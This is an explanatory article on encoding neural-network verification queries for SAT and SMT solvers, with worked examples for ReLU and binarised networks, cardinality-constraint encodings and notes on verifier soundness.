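# SAT and SMT encodings for verifying neural networks: propositional logic for binarised networks, real arithmetic for continuous ones

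## What does a logic solver check about a neural network?

Formal verification of neural networks aims to prove statements about trained networks for every input in a stated set. Some methods use a logic solver for the proof. The user writes the network and the property as one formula, and the solver searches for values that make the formula true. For a binarised network, whose weights and activations take only two values, the formula needs only propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), so a SAT solver can decide it. If the network computes with real numbers, the formula also needs arithmetic, which requires an SMT solver.

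Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella were the first to encode a neural network as constraints for verification, in 2010, according to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Their method could handle about 20 hidden neurons. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verification tools since 2020. Eleven teams entered the latest edition, and one of its benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the neurons layer by layer on a graphics card and, where the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. It answers the same kind of query as a logic solver, though it is not an SMT solver in the narrow sense.

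### A trained network is a fixed function

Training chooses the numbers in a network. Once training ends the numbers stay put, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. In a feedforward network the computation passes through a sequence of layers without loops. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Write vₖ for the values of layer k, Wₖ for its weights and bₖ for its biases. With the most common activation, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0, one layer computes

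vₖ = max(0, Wₖ vₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

component by component, and the next layer does the same with its own weights. In a classifier the last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, one of the founding papers of the field, use a toy network that shows all of this. It has one input x, two hidden neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two. (They describe the output as identical to the input. Their equations in fact give |x|, which agrees with x on the non-negative inputs that they go on to ask about.)

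### The verification query

A property consists of a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then meet. The verification query is whether any permitted input makes the network violate the property. For example, the property might be that the toy network's output is below 0.5 for every input between 0 and 1. The solver then searches for values that satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and output ≥ 0.5. One solution is x = 0.5, which gives an output of 0.5, so the property does not hold.

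The user wants to know that every permitted input makes the network produce a good output. This is true exactly when no permitted input produces a bad output, so the solver receives the input condition, the network and the *negated* output condition, joined by "and". VNN-COMP specification files follow the same convention and define a counterexample.

Robustness is the property that researchers study most. It says that no change of at most ε to each component of a given input alters the predicted class. The measure of change here is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single component. Let c be the given input, t the class that the network predicts for it, f the network and z its vector of scores. The query is

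⋀ (cᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + ε) ∧ z = f(x) ∧ ⋁ (zⱼ ≥ zₜ)

where the big "and" on the left runs over all input components i, and the big "or" on the right over all classes j other than t. The left part confines x to a box around c, the middle part ties the scores to the input, and the right part states that some other class at least draws level.

Definitions of robustness differ in whether the label must be correct, which matters when comparing results. Katz and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, so a network can be perfectly robust and still wrong. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, require the label to stay correct, so an image the network already misclassifies can never count as robust.

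Robustness is also local, so a proof for one photograph does not cover another. Katz and colleagues describe a global version, which compares the outputs of two copies of the network on any two inputs that lie close together. The second copy doubles the number of neurons, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small box. Katz and colleagues could prove the global property only for small networks. A solver can also use a formula containing two networks to check equivalence, which means that a compressed network always gives the same answer as the original.

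A solver cannot check that a network "recognises cats", because nobody has defined that in terms of pixels. Albarghouthi is among those who think asking the right question is harder than answering it.

### What the answers mean

"Satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists, and the solver returns it. The user can run the network on that input to confirm the violation. "Unsatisfiable" means that no permitted input violates the property, so the property is proved. In practice, the solver may also time out or return "unknown", and neither result shows whether the property holds.

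One run of the network exposes a wrong "satisfiable" answer, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer looks the same as a correct one. The competition organisers do not know the true answer for most instances. Because of this, when two tools disagree, the rules require the tool that claims a violation to produce an input that demonstrates it. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

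Even a large number of tests can miss errors that a solver would rule out or find. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its prototype neural version issues one of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side). Katz and colleagues point out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out a faulty advisory somewhere between the tested points. A box of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs, and even a finite set can be too large to test exhaustively. If each of the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit may move up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 375 digits.

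Testers can search for errors with adversarial attacks, which follow the network's gradient towards inputs that it gets wrong and often succeed within seconds. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured what such attacks can miss. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 chosen points and to classify the other inputs nearby correctly. Then they attacked each network with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 gradient steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest input that the network classified correctly. A cube of that half-width fills about one part in 10⁸² of the permitted box. The misclassified region may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has no realistic chance of hitting it.

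Zhou and colleagues created these holes on purpose, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary training leaves any. They do show that a counterexample can exist even when a very thorough attack fails to find one.

### SAT, clauses and a run by hand

SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes a propositional formula true. Solvers take the formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which joins clauses by "and". A clause joins literals by "or", and a literal is a variable p or its negation ¬p. An assignment therefore makes the formula true if every clause has at least one true literal.

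Any propositional formula can be converted to CNF, but multiplying out the brackets can make it exponentially longer. Tseitin's transformation avoids this by giving each subformula its own variable. For example, the clauses (¬t ∨ p), (¬t ∨ q) and (t ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q) make a new variable t equivalent to "p and q". The resulting formula's length grows in proportion to the original's, and it is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

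Modern SAT solvers search by conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. It grew out of the DPLL procedure of the early 1960s (the letters stand for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), which alternates between guessing and deduction. The deduction step is unit propagation: when all literals of a clause but one are false, the last one has to be true. What CDCL adds is a lesson from each failure. Take four clauses:

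1. (¬p ∨ q)
2. (¬p ∨ r)
3. (¬q ∨ ¬r)
4. (p ∨ s)

No clause has a single literal, so there is nothing to propagate and the solver must guess. Suppose it starts with s.

| Step | What the solver does | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides that s is true | s true |
| 2 | Decides that p is true | s, p true |
| 3 | Propagates: clause 1 forces q, clause 2 forces r | s, p, q, r true |
| 4 | Finds a conflict: clause 3 is false | as before |
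| 5 | Learns the clause (¬p) and undoes both decisions | none |
| 6 | Propagates: p is false, so clause 4 forces s | p false, s true |
| 7 | Decides that q is false, and every clause holds | p, q false, s true, r free |

The solver derives the learned clause in step 5 by working backwards. Clause 3 failed because q and r were both true. Clause 2 had forced r to be true because p was true, so the solver combines clauses 2 and 3, cancels r against ¬r, and obtains (¬p ∨ ¬q). This operation is called resolution. Clause 1 had forced q to be true, also because p was true, so resolving (¬p ∨ ¬q) with clause 1 leaves (¬p). Since (¬p) follows from the first three clauses alone, it remains true whatever the solver guesses later.

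The decision on s played no part in the conflict and does not appear in the learned clause, so the solver can jump back over it. With ten such irrelevant decisions, a search without learning might reach the same contradiction in each of the 1,024 combinations of their values. The learned clause rules it out in all of them.

Suppose a fifth clause, (p ∨ ¬s), is added after the solver has learned (¬p). Propagation makes p false, clause 4 then forces s to be true, and the new clause forces s to be false. This conflict depends on no decision, so the solver has nothing to undo and the formula is unsatisfiable. If the clauses had described a network and a negated property, this result would prove the property.

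### SMT and the division of labour in DPLL(T)

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT by allowing statements from a theory, called atoms, where a SAT formula can contain only Boolean variables. The theory fixes what the symbols in an atom mean. There are theories of strings, arrays and machine numbers, but linear real arithmetic matters most for neural networks. Its atoms compare sums such as 2x + 3y with a constant. The constants are rational, the variables range over the real numbers, and two variables cannot be multiplied together.

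Most SMT solvers follow an architecture called DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory. A SAT engine replaces every atom with a plain propositional variable and handles the "and" and "or" structure, while a theory solver checks whether the atoms the engine has chosen can all be true at once. Albarghouthi summarises this as the theory solver handling conjunctions and the SAT engine handling disjunctions.

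A very small classifier shows the exchange between them. It has one input x, no activation function, and three scores: z₁ = 2x, z₂ = 1 − x and z₃ = x − 0.5. At x = 0.5 the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the network predicts class 1. Is it robust for ε = 0.1? The query has four atoms:

- A: x ≥ 0.4
- B: x ≤ 0.6
- C: 1 − x ≥ 2x (class 2 draws level)
- D: x − 0.5 ≥ 2x (class 3 draws level)

The SAT engine works on A ∧ B ∧ (C ∨ D). A and B must be true, and suppose the engine tries C. The theory solver simplifies C to x ≤ 1/3, which contradicts the bound x ≥ 0.4 from A. It returns this conflict, and the engine adds the clause (¬A ∨ ¬C). Since A is true, C must be false, so D must be true. But D simplifies to x ≤ −0.5, which also contradicts A, so the engine adds (¬A ∨ ¬D). Propagation alone now produces a contradiction, so the query is unsatisfiable and the network is robust at this point.

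With ε = 0.2, the lower limit drops to 0.3. The engine tries C again, and the theory solver now finds x = 0.3, where class 2 scores 0.7 and class 1 scores 0.6. The answer is "satisfiable", with a counterexample that is easy to check by hand.

The simplest version of DPLL(T) would have blocked the whole rejected combination A ∧ B ∧ C. A clause that names only the clashing atoms is shorter and excludes more of the search at once. This matters a good deal in a ReLU network, where every neuron may add an "or" to those from the negated property.

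### Sound, complete, exact

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Neither is much use without the other. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless. Katz and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition of soundness, which also requires every "satisfiable" answer to be correct.

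Soundness and completeness also apply to the encoding, the translation from network to formula. In Albarghouthi's usage, an encoding is sound if the formula includes every behaviour of the network, and complete if it adds no others. An encoding that is both is exact, meaning that every solution of the formula corresponds to a real computation of the network, and vice versa. An encoding can also be sound but incomplete. For example, linear arithmetic cannot express the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation, but it can express the weaker statement that for inputs between 0 and 1 the output lies between 0.5 and 0.73. A property proved from this looser formula still holds for the real network, but a counterexample may be spurious, because the network might never produce the output that the solver assigned.

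A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong answers when implemented as a program. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, on their planted instances. On two networks with average-pooling layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both set to split cases on the neurons, wrongly reported all ten false properties as proved. Both tools used a library that, without warning, treated every pooling window as moving by exactly its own width. The library's developers have since fixed it. A 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, wrongly reported 19 of 20 properties of two small vision transformers as proved, and the cause remains unknown. The α,β-CROWN team then proposed a benchmark of this kind for the competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes its instances as all satisfiable, so any "unsatisfiable"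 reply indicates a bug.

### Decidable is not the same as feasible

A problem is decidable if some program halts with the right answer on every instance, however long it takes. Satisfiability in propositional logic is decidable because n variables have only 2ⁿ assignments, and a program can try them all. Linear real arithmetic is also decidable. First-order logic in general is not, as Alonzo Church proved in 1936.

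People often confuse whether a problem is decidable with how long it takes to solve. A formula with 300 independent yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The problem is decidable because a program could try them all, but doing so one by one would take impractically long. Aிverifier that times out therefore doesn't show that a problem is undecidable. It may need more time or a better algorithm.

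The usual measure of difficulty is the class NP. It contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness that a program can check in time polynomial in the size of the problem. SAT is in NP because a program can check a proposed assignment in one pass through the clauses.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them.

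SAT is NP-complete, and Katz and colleagues proved the same for queries about ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. A "satisfiable" answer to such a query has a short witness, an input that a program can check by running the network. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not predict how long a particular network will take, and SAT solvers routinely solve large formulas whose structure suits them. A user who hopes for a proof needs an "unsatisfiable" answer, and no known kind of evidence for those answers is always short. Checking one without trusting the solver requires a record of the solver's steps, which can be far longer than the formula.

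## Why can a binarised network be written in propositional logic?

A neuron in a binarised network has two possible outputs, so a propositional variable can represent its output. Between one layer of outputs and the next, however, the network computes with real numbers, including averages and standard deviations from training. Narodytska and colleagues showed how to eliminate these numbers without changing any output. Each neuron's output then depends only on whether at least k of a given set of literals are true.

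### One block of the network

Narodytska and colleagues describe the network as a chain of blocks. A block receives n values x₁, …, xₙ, each −1 or 1, and each of its neurons performs three steps:

1. It computes the sum y = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. The weights aᵢ are −1 or 1, and the bias b may be any real number.
2. It applies batch normalisation, z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ.
3. It outputs the sign of z, which is 1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

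Batch normalisation is a rescaling that makes training more stable. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y over the current batch of examples, and the training procedure learns α and γ. After training, all four are constants and σ is positive. Convolutional layers fit the same description, except that each neuron takes only a small patch of the input. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a window. The largest of several ±1 values is 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1, so max pooling is a logical "or".

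The paper's example is a neuron with two inputs, weights (1, −1), b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. For the input (−1, 1), the sum is y = −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, so z = 0.12 × (−2.4)/2 + 0.1 = −0.044 and the output is −1. With two inputs, one could list the outputs for all four possible cases, but with 100 inputs the list would need about 10³⁰ rows.

### Folding the normalisation into a threshold

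Only the sign of z reaches the next block, so its exact value is irrelevant. Suppose first that α is positive. Moving γ to the other side of z ≥ 0 and multiplying by σ/α gives

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ τ, where τ = μ − b − σγ/α.

The left side adds and subtracts ones, so it is an integer. An integer is at least τ exactly when it is at least τ rounded up, so the integer C = ⌈τ⌉ can replace the real threshold without changing the result for any input.

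In the example, τ = −0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2/0.12 ≈ −1.27, so C = −1. This integer replaces the bias and the four normalisation constants, and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.

If α is negative, multiplying by σ/α reverses the inequality. The neuron then outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum is at most τ, and therefore at most ⌊τ⌋. Narodytska and colleagues cover this case only briefly, replacing the ceiling with the floor but referring back to the formulas for positive α, in which the inequality points the other way. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (Supplementary Material)*, correctly use "at least" with the ceiling for a positive scale and "at most" with the floor for a negative one.

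If α in the example becomes −0.12 and γ becomes −0.1, every z changes sign. None of them is zero, so the new neuron must output the opposite of the old one. The ratio γ/α is unchanged, so τ is still −1.27. Its floor is −2, and the correct condition x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2 holds only for the input (−1, 1), as it should. If the inequality were not reversed, the condition would be x₁ − x₂ ≥ −2, which every input satisfies.

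When α is zero, the input has no influence at all, and the output is the sign of γ.

### From a threshold to a count

Variables in a SAT solver are true or false, so the inputs, which are 1 or −1, have to be rewritten. Let pᵢ be a Boolean variable that counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, so that xᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. A term with weight 1 becomes 2pᵢ − 1. A term with weight −1 becomes 1 − 2pᵢ, which equals 2(1 − pᵢ) − 1, and 1 − pᵢ is the value of ¬pᵢ. Each term therefore has the form 2lᵢ − 1, where lᵢ is the literal pᵢ if the weight is 1 and ¬pᵢ if the weight is −1. The literal lᵢ is true when the input has the same sign as its weight.

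Adding up the terms turns the condition into 2(l₁ + … + lₙ) − n ≥ C. Solving for the count and rounding up once more gives

q ⇔ (l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ k), where k = ⌈(n + C)/2⌉

and q is true exactly when the neuron outputs 1. This is a reified cardinality constraint. The cardinality part compares a number of true literals with k, and the word "reified" means that a variable, q, records whether the comparison holds.

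The example has n = 2 and C = −1, so k = 1. Its literals are p₁ and ¬p₂, and at least one of them must be true. The neuron is "p₁ or not p₂", as all four inputs confirm:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | z | Output | x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1 | p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.076 | 1 | yes | true |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.196 | 1 | yes | true |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.044 | −1 | no | false |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.076 | 1 | yes | true |

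Three clauses express the equivalence between q and this "or": (¬q ∨ p₁ ∨ ¬p₂), (q ∨ ¬p₁) and (q ∨ p₂).

For a negative scale, the same substitution gives "at most m of the literals are true", with m = ⌊(n + τ)/2⌋. This is equivalent to at least n − m of the literals being false, so negating every literal restores the "at least" form. In the example with reversed signs, m = 0, so both negated literals must be true and the neuron is ¬p₁ ∧ p₂.

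Some neurons turn out to be constant. If k is zero or negative, q is always true, and if k exceeds n, it is always false. Both kinds of neuron need only a single one-literal clause. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, give an example with three inputs that contains one ordinary and one constant neuron. The first has weights (1, −1, 1), b = 0, α = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.1. Its threshold is τ = 0, so k = ⌈3/2⌉ = 2 and the neuron needs at least two of p₁, ¬p₂ and p₃. The second has weights (−1, −1, 1), μ = −1 and γ = 0.2, with the other constants unchanged. This gives τ = −3 and k = 0, so the neuron is always on. (The paper's general formula for k subtracts the number of negative weights where it should add it. On the first neuron this slip would give a threshold of 0 instead of 2.)

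An input with weight 0 drops out of the sum, so n counts only the inputs with non-zero weights. If the activations are 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, as in Jia and Rinard's networks, the factor of 2 disappears, and k is ⌈τ⌉ plus the number of negative weights.

### Counting with clauses

Some solvers accept a cardinality constraint directly, without the translation into clauses that an ordinary SAT solver needs. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) write a whole neuron on one line of their solver's input file. Their example is also "at least two of p₁, ¬p₂ and p₃".

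The direct translation uses no new variables. If at least two of three literals are true, then no two of them can both be false, and if q is false, no two can both be true. This takes six clauses:

- (¬q ∨ l₁ ∨ l₂), (¬q ∨ l₁ ∨ l₃), (¬q ∨ l₂ ∨ l₃)
- (q ∨ ¬l₁ ∨ ¬l₂), (q ∨ ¬l₁ ∨ ¬l₃), (q ∨ ¬l₂ ∨ ¬l₃)

For "at least k of n", the first group contains one clause for each choice of n − k + 1 literals, and the second group contains one for each choice of k literals. The total is C(n + 1, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of n + 1. For a neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50, that is about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses.

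Narodytska and colleagues avoid this explosion with the sequential counter, which Sinz introduced in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints* in 2005. It goes through the literals one at a time and keeps a running count. An auxiliary variable s(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. The counter starts with

- s(1, 1) ⇔ l₁
- s(1, j) is false for j from 2 to k

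and continues, for i from 2 to n, with

- s(i, 1) ⇔ lᵢ ∨ s(i − 1, 1)
- s(i, j) ⇔ (lᵢ ∧ s(i − 1, j − 1)) ∨ s(i − 1, j) for j from 2 to k.

The last line covers the two ways of having j true literals among the first i. Either there are already j among the first i − 1, or there are j − 1 and the ith literal is true. The neuron's output is the final entry, q ⇔ s(n, k).

Consider "at least 2 of 3" on an input that makes the first and third literals true:

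| i | lᵢ | s(i, 1) | s(i, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | true | true |

In the last row, l₃ and s(2, 1) are both true, so the count reaches 2 and the neuron outputs 1. If l₃ were false, s(3, 2) would be false and the neuron would output −1.

Each of these equivalences becomes a few short clauses. With A for s(i − 1, j − 1), B for s(i − 1, j) and S for s(i, j), the general step takes four:

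(¬lᵢ ∨ ¬A ∨ S), (¬B ∨ S), (¬S ∨ B ∨ lᵢ), (¬S ∨ B ∨ A)

The counter uses n × k auxiliary variables and roughly four times as many clauses. The "at least 2 of 3" neuron needs 6 auxiliary variables and 19 clauses, so the six direct clauses are better there. With 100 inputs and k = 50, the counter needs 5,000 auxiliary variables and just under 20,000 clauses, while the direct encoding needs 2 × 10²⁹ clauses.

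Sinz's version is about half as long, with 2nk + n − 3k − 1 clauses. It only has to enforce "at most k", so he keeps the clauses that make a counter variable true when enough literals are true and omits those that make it false when too few are. *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdos Discrepancy Properties* (2014), which applies the counter to a problem in number theory, writes out both sets and explains the omission. A neuron needs both because later layers may use its output with either sign. With only the first set, the solver could set s(n, k) to true when too few literals were true, and the formula would allow outputs that the network never produces.

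Writing both directions also gives each auxiliary variable exactly one possible value for each input, which matters when counting counterexamples. In *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* (2018), Wynn found that the usual versions of three encodings, including the sequential counter, leave some auxiliary variables undetermined. One solution of the original problem can then correspond to a very large number of solutions of the formula.

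Smaller encodings exist. Sinz also describes a counter that adds the literals as binary numbers, using at most 7n clauses and 2n auxiliary variables for "at most k". The clauses for both directions roughly double the first figure, so the neuron with 100 inputs would need about 1,400 clauses. The disadvantage is in propagation. As soon as k literals are true under an "at most k" constraint, unit propagation in the sequential counter sets all the others to false. With the binary counter, the solver may have to search for the same conclusion. (Yang and colleagues put the cost of a neuron at a number of variables and clauses proportional to n. This fits a binary counter, but the sequential counter also grows with k.)

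In *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* (2026), Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux encode "at most k" in about 4n clauses when k is small compared with n, and in about 2n when k is smaller still. For large k, Sinz's binary counter remains the smallest encoding known. Many neurons have a large k, since a threshold τ near zero puts k near n/2. Krapivin and colleagues also disprove Sinz's claim that every encoding needs at least n clauses, since a number proportional to log n is enough when k is within a constant of n.

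### Choosing the largest score

The last block has no normalisation and no sign. It computes the class scores wᵢ = aᵢ · x + bᵢ, where aᵢ is now a whole row of ±1 weights. The scores are real numbers, but the formula needs only their order. For each pair of classes, let the variable d(i, j) be true exactly when wᵢ ≥ wⱼ, which means

(aᵢ − aⱼ) · x ≥ bⱼ − bᵢ.

Where the two rows have the same weight, the difference is 0 and the input drops out. Where they differ, it is 2 or −2. Let D be the set of inputs on which the rows differ, and |D| their number. Dividing by 2 leaves a sum over D in which each input has weight 1 or −1, namely its weight in row i, and the threshold is (bⱼ − bᵢ)/2. This is the same kind of condition as in an ordinary neuron. The earlier derivation therefore applies, with the result

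d(i, j) ⇔ at least ⌈|D|/2 + (bⱼ − bᵢ)/4⌉ of the literals over D are true.

The literal is p where row i has 1 and row j has −1, and ¬p where row i has −1 and row j has 1. The 2018 paper has a misprint at this step. Its first index set requires an input to have both weight 1 and weight −1 in row i, so the set is empty. It should contain the inputs with weight 1 in row i and −1 in row j.

In the paper's example, the rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the biases are −0.5 and 0.2. The rows differ on both inputs, so the threshold is ⌈1 + 0.7/4⌉ = 2 and class 1 wins exactly when p₁ and ¬p₂ are both true. The scores confirm this, since the input (1, −1) gives class 1 a score of 1.5 and class 2 a score of −1.8, while each of the other three inputs gives class 2 the higher score.

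The network predicts class i when d(i, j) is true for every j. The paper's general formula for this sums over the wrong index and would select the *lowest* score, though its worked example is correct. Narodytska and colleagues assume that no two scores are equal.

Zero weights complicate the last block because corresponding entries in two rows can then differ by 1 as well as 2, so dividing by 2 no longer leaves equal weights. The 2020 paper handles a condition such as 2p₁ + p₂ ≥ 2 by adding a copy p₁′ with the same value as p₁ and requiring at least two of p₁, p₁′ and p₂ to be true.

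### Encoding the pixels

The derivation requires the first block to receive ±1 values, but a pixel in a greyscale image usually has an integer brightness between 0 and 255. In their general formula, Narodytska and colleagues represent these integers in binary and add constraints that keep the change to each pixel between −ε and ε and the result within the valid range. For their experiments, they simplified this by placing a normalisation and a sign function before the first block, so that each pixel becomes a single bit, bright or dark. This lowered accuracy by less than one per cent.

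With that layer in place, a pixel's range enters the formula only as a bit that is either fixed or free. Suppose a pixel's bit changes at a brightness of 100, and ε is 3. A pixel of brightness 40 can only move between 37 and 43, so its bit is fixed. At brightness 98, the range runs from 95 to 101, so the bit may take either value. The general rule, described in the 2020 paper, is to apply the layer to both ends of the range, fix the bit if the results agree, and leave it free if they don't.

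This is exact because each bit depends on only one pixel, so whatever values the solver chooses for the free bits, some permitted image produces all of them at once. To recover that image, the user moves each free pixel to the end of its range that gives the chosen bit. The same argument works when brightness is a real number, so a box containing infinitely many images reduces to a finite set of bit patterns.

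Jia and Rinard retain more detail by rounding each pixel to a multiple of a step s. For handwritten digits, with brightness between 0 and 1, they use s = 0.61 and let each pixel change by up to 0.3. The step is slightly more than twice the largest change, so a pixel's range can cross at most one rounding boundary. Each rounded pixel therefore has at most two possible values, a known constant and that constant plus s. After moving the constants into the threshold and dividing by s, we again have a neuron that compares a count with a whole number.

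When the inputs are bits from the start, Yang and colleagues measure a change to an image by the number of flipped bits. The condition that at most ε bits differ from the given image is already a cardinality constraint, with one literal per bit.

### Robustness and equivalence

In the robustness query, the input condition now applies to bits, and the block constraints describe the network. A single clause encodes the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the correct class t. It contains d(j, t) for every j other than t, so a network with ten classes needs only nine comparisons rather than a full ranking.

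The neurons worked out above can be assembled into a complete network. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ ⇔ p₁ ∨ ¬p₂
- h₂ ⇔ ¬p₁ ∧ p₂

Its last block applies the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the hidden neurons. Class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 exactly when ¬h₁ ∨ h₂ is true. On the input (1, 1), h₁ is true and h₂ is false, so the network predicts class 1. Suppose this is the correct label.

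If only x₁ can change, the query is p₂ ∧ (¬h₁ ∨ h₂), together with the two definitions. Setting p₁ to false makes h₁ false and h₂ true, so the query is satisfiable and the counterexample is (−1, 1). If only x₂ can change, p₁ replaces p₂ in the query. Since p₁ must then be true, h₁ is true and h₂ is false, which makes the clause (¬h₁ ∨ h₂) false. The query is unsatisfiable, and propagation alone proves that changing x₂ cannot alter the prediction.

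To check whether two networks are equivalent, the user encodes both in one formula with shared input variables and adds the condition that their predicted classes differ. In the small network, h₂ is always the opposite of h₁, so a compressed version could drop h₂ and predict class 1 whenever h₁ is true. The combined formula would then have no solution. Narodytska and colleagues suggest using the same query to test whether the order of two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating, affects the network's prediction.

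A formula can also encode whether a single change, applied to every image in a set, makes the network misclassify at least a given share of them. It contains one copy of the network per image. The copies share the variables for the change, and one more cardinality constraint counts the misclassified images.

### Sharing counts between neurons

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) independently developed a SAT encoding and released it in October 2017, while the paper by Narodytska and colleagues was under review. Their paper, *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, treats the network as a digital circuit. For each input of a neuron, a gate tests whether the input bit equals the weight bit. A counter adds up the matches, and a comparator checks whether they make up at least half of the inputs. These matches are the true literals lᵢ of the other derivation.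 The threshold is always one half because the neurons have no batch normalisation and take the bias as one more input. A second circuit tests for the unwanted behaviour, and standard chip-design tools convert both circuits together into clauses.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for repeated work. All neurons in a fully connected layer read the same inputs, so two neurons with equal weights on some of the inputs count the same matches there. The circuit can do that part of the count once and pass the result to both. Their example has three neurons and six inputs, with weights written here as + and −:

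| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | + | − |
| 1 | + | − | − |
| 2 | − | − | + |
| 3 | − | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | + | + |

Neurons 1 and 2 can share the count over inputs 0 and 2, and neurons 2 and 3 can share the count over inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5. Neuron 2's count is then the sum of the two shared counts. The circuit counts 12 matches instead of 18.

A factoring is a set I of at least two neurons and a set J of inputs such that all neurons in I have the same weight on each input in J. It saves (|I| − 1) × |J| matches, because the count for one neuron is reused for the others. Several factorings can coexist if no weight belongs to more than one of them. Finding the best factoring is NP-hard, and Cheng and colleagues prove that approximating the best saving arbitrarily closely is also hard, under a standard assumption. They therefore use a greedy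 method. For each neuron, the program tries every unused weight, finds the other neurons with the same weight on that input, and looks for further inputs on which a group of these neurons has equal weights. It keeps the factoring with the largest saving and moves on to the next neuron.

Factoring about halved the solving time in most of their tests. Narodytska and colleagues (2020), however, expect little sharing in standard networks, because training imposes no pattern on the signs. A rough estimate suggests a modest gain. Two rows of random signs agree on about half of their inputs, so sharing between pairs of neurons would save about a quarter of the counting. In larger groups, more neurons can share the counting, but they have fewer inputs in common.

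### What the encoding depends on

Binary weights alone are not enough. Consider a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) for real inputs between 0 and 1. Its weights are 1 and −1, but its output can be any real number from 0 to 1, while a finite set of Boolean variables has only finitely many assignments. The activations have to be binary too. (Activations with a few bits each are also finite, but the formula must then do arithmetic on the bits.)

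There must also be finitely many possible inputs, or they must reduce to finitely many cases, as the pixels do once each has its own bit. Suppose two neurons read the real inputs directly, one turning on when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 and the other when x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5. They can never both be on, but this follows from arithmetic. A propositional formula with one variable per neuron would need an extra clause to rule that case out, and someone would first have to work out all such facts for the whole layer.

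A network with binary activations and finitely many possible inputs can be written as a propositional formula even if its weights are arbitrary real numbers. For example, a neuron with weights 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2 maps each of eight possible binary inputs to one bit. But its terms contribute unequally, so the number of true literals does not determine the output. Binary weights make the terms contribute equally, so the output can be found by counting true literals, which makes the compact formula possible.

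The normalisation constants must also stay fixed after training. If the program recomputed μ and σ from each new batch, the prediction for one image would depend on the other images in its batch, and the network would not be a fixed function of its input.

The derivation assumes exact arithmetic. A program that evaluates z in floating point could get the wrong sign when z is very close to zero, and the formula would then describe a slightly different network from the one the program runs. Programmers can avoid this by storing the integer C and the direction of the inequality in place of the bias and the four normalisation constants. The program then compares two integers, as the formula does.

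## How do SAT solvers cope with the resulting formulas?

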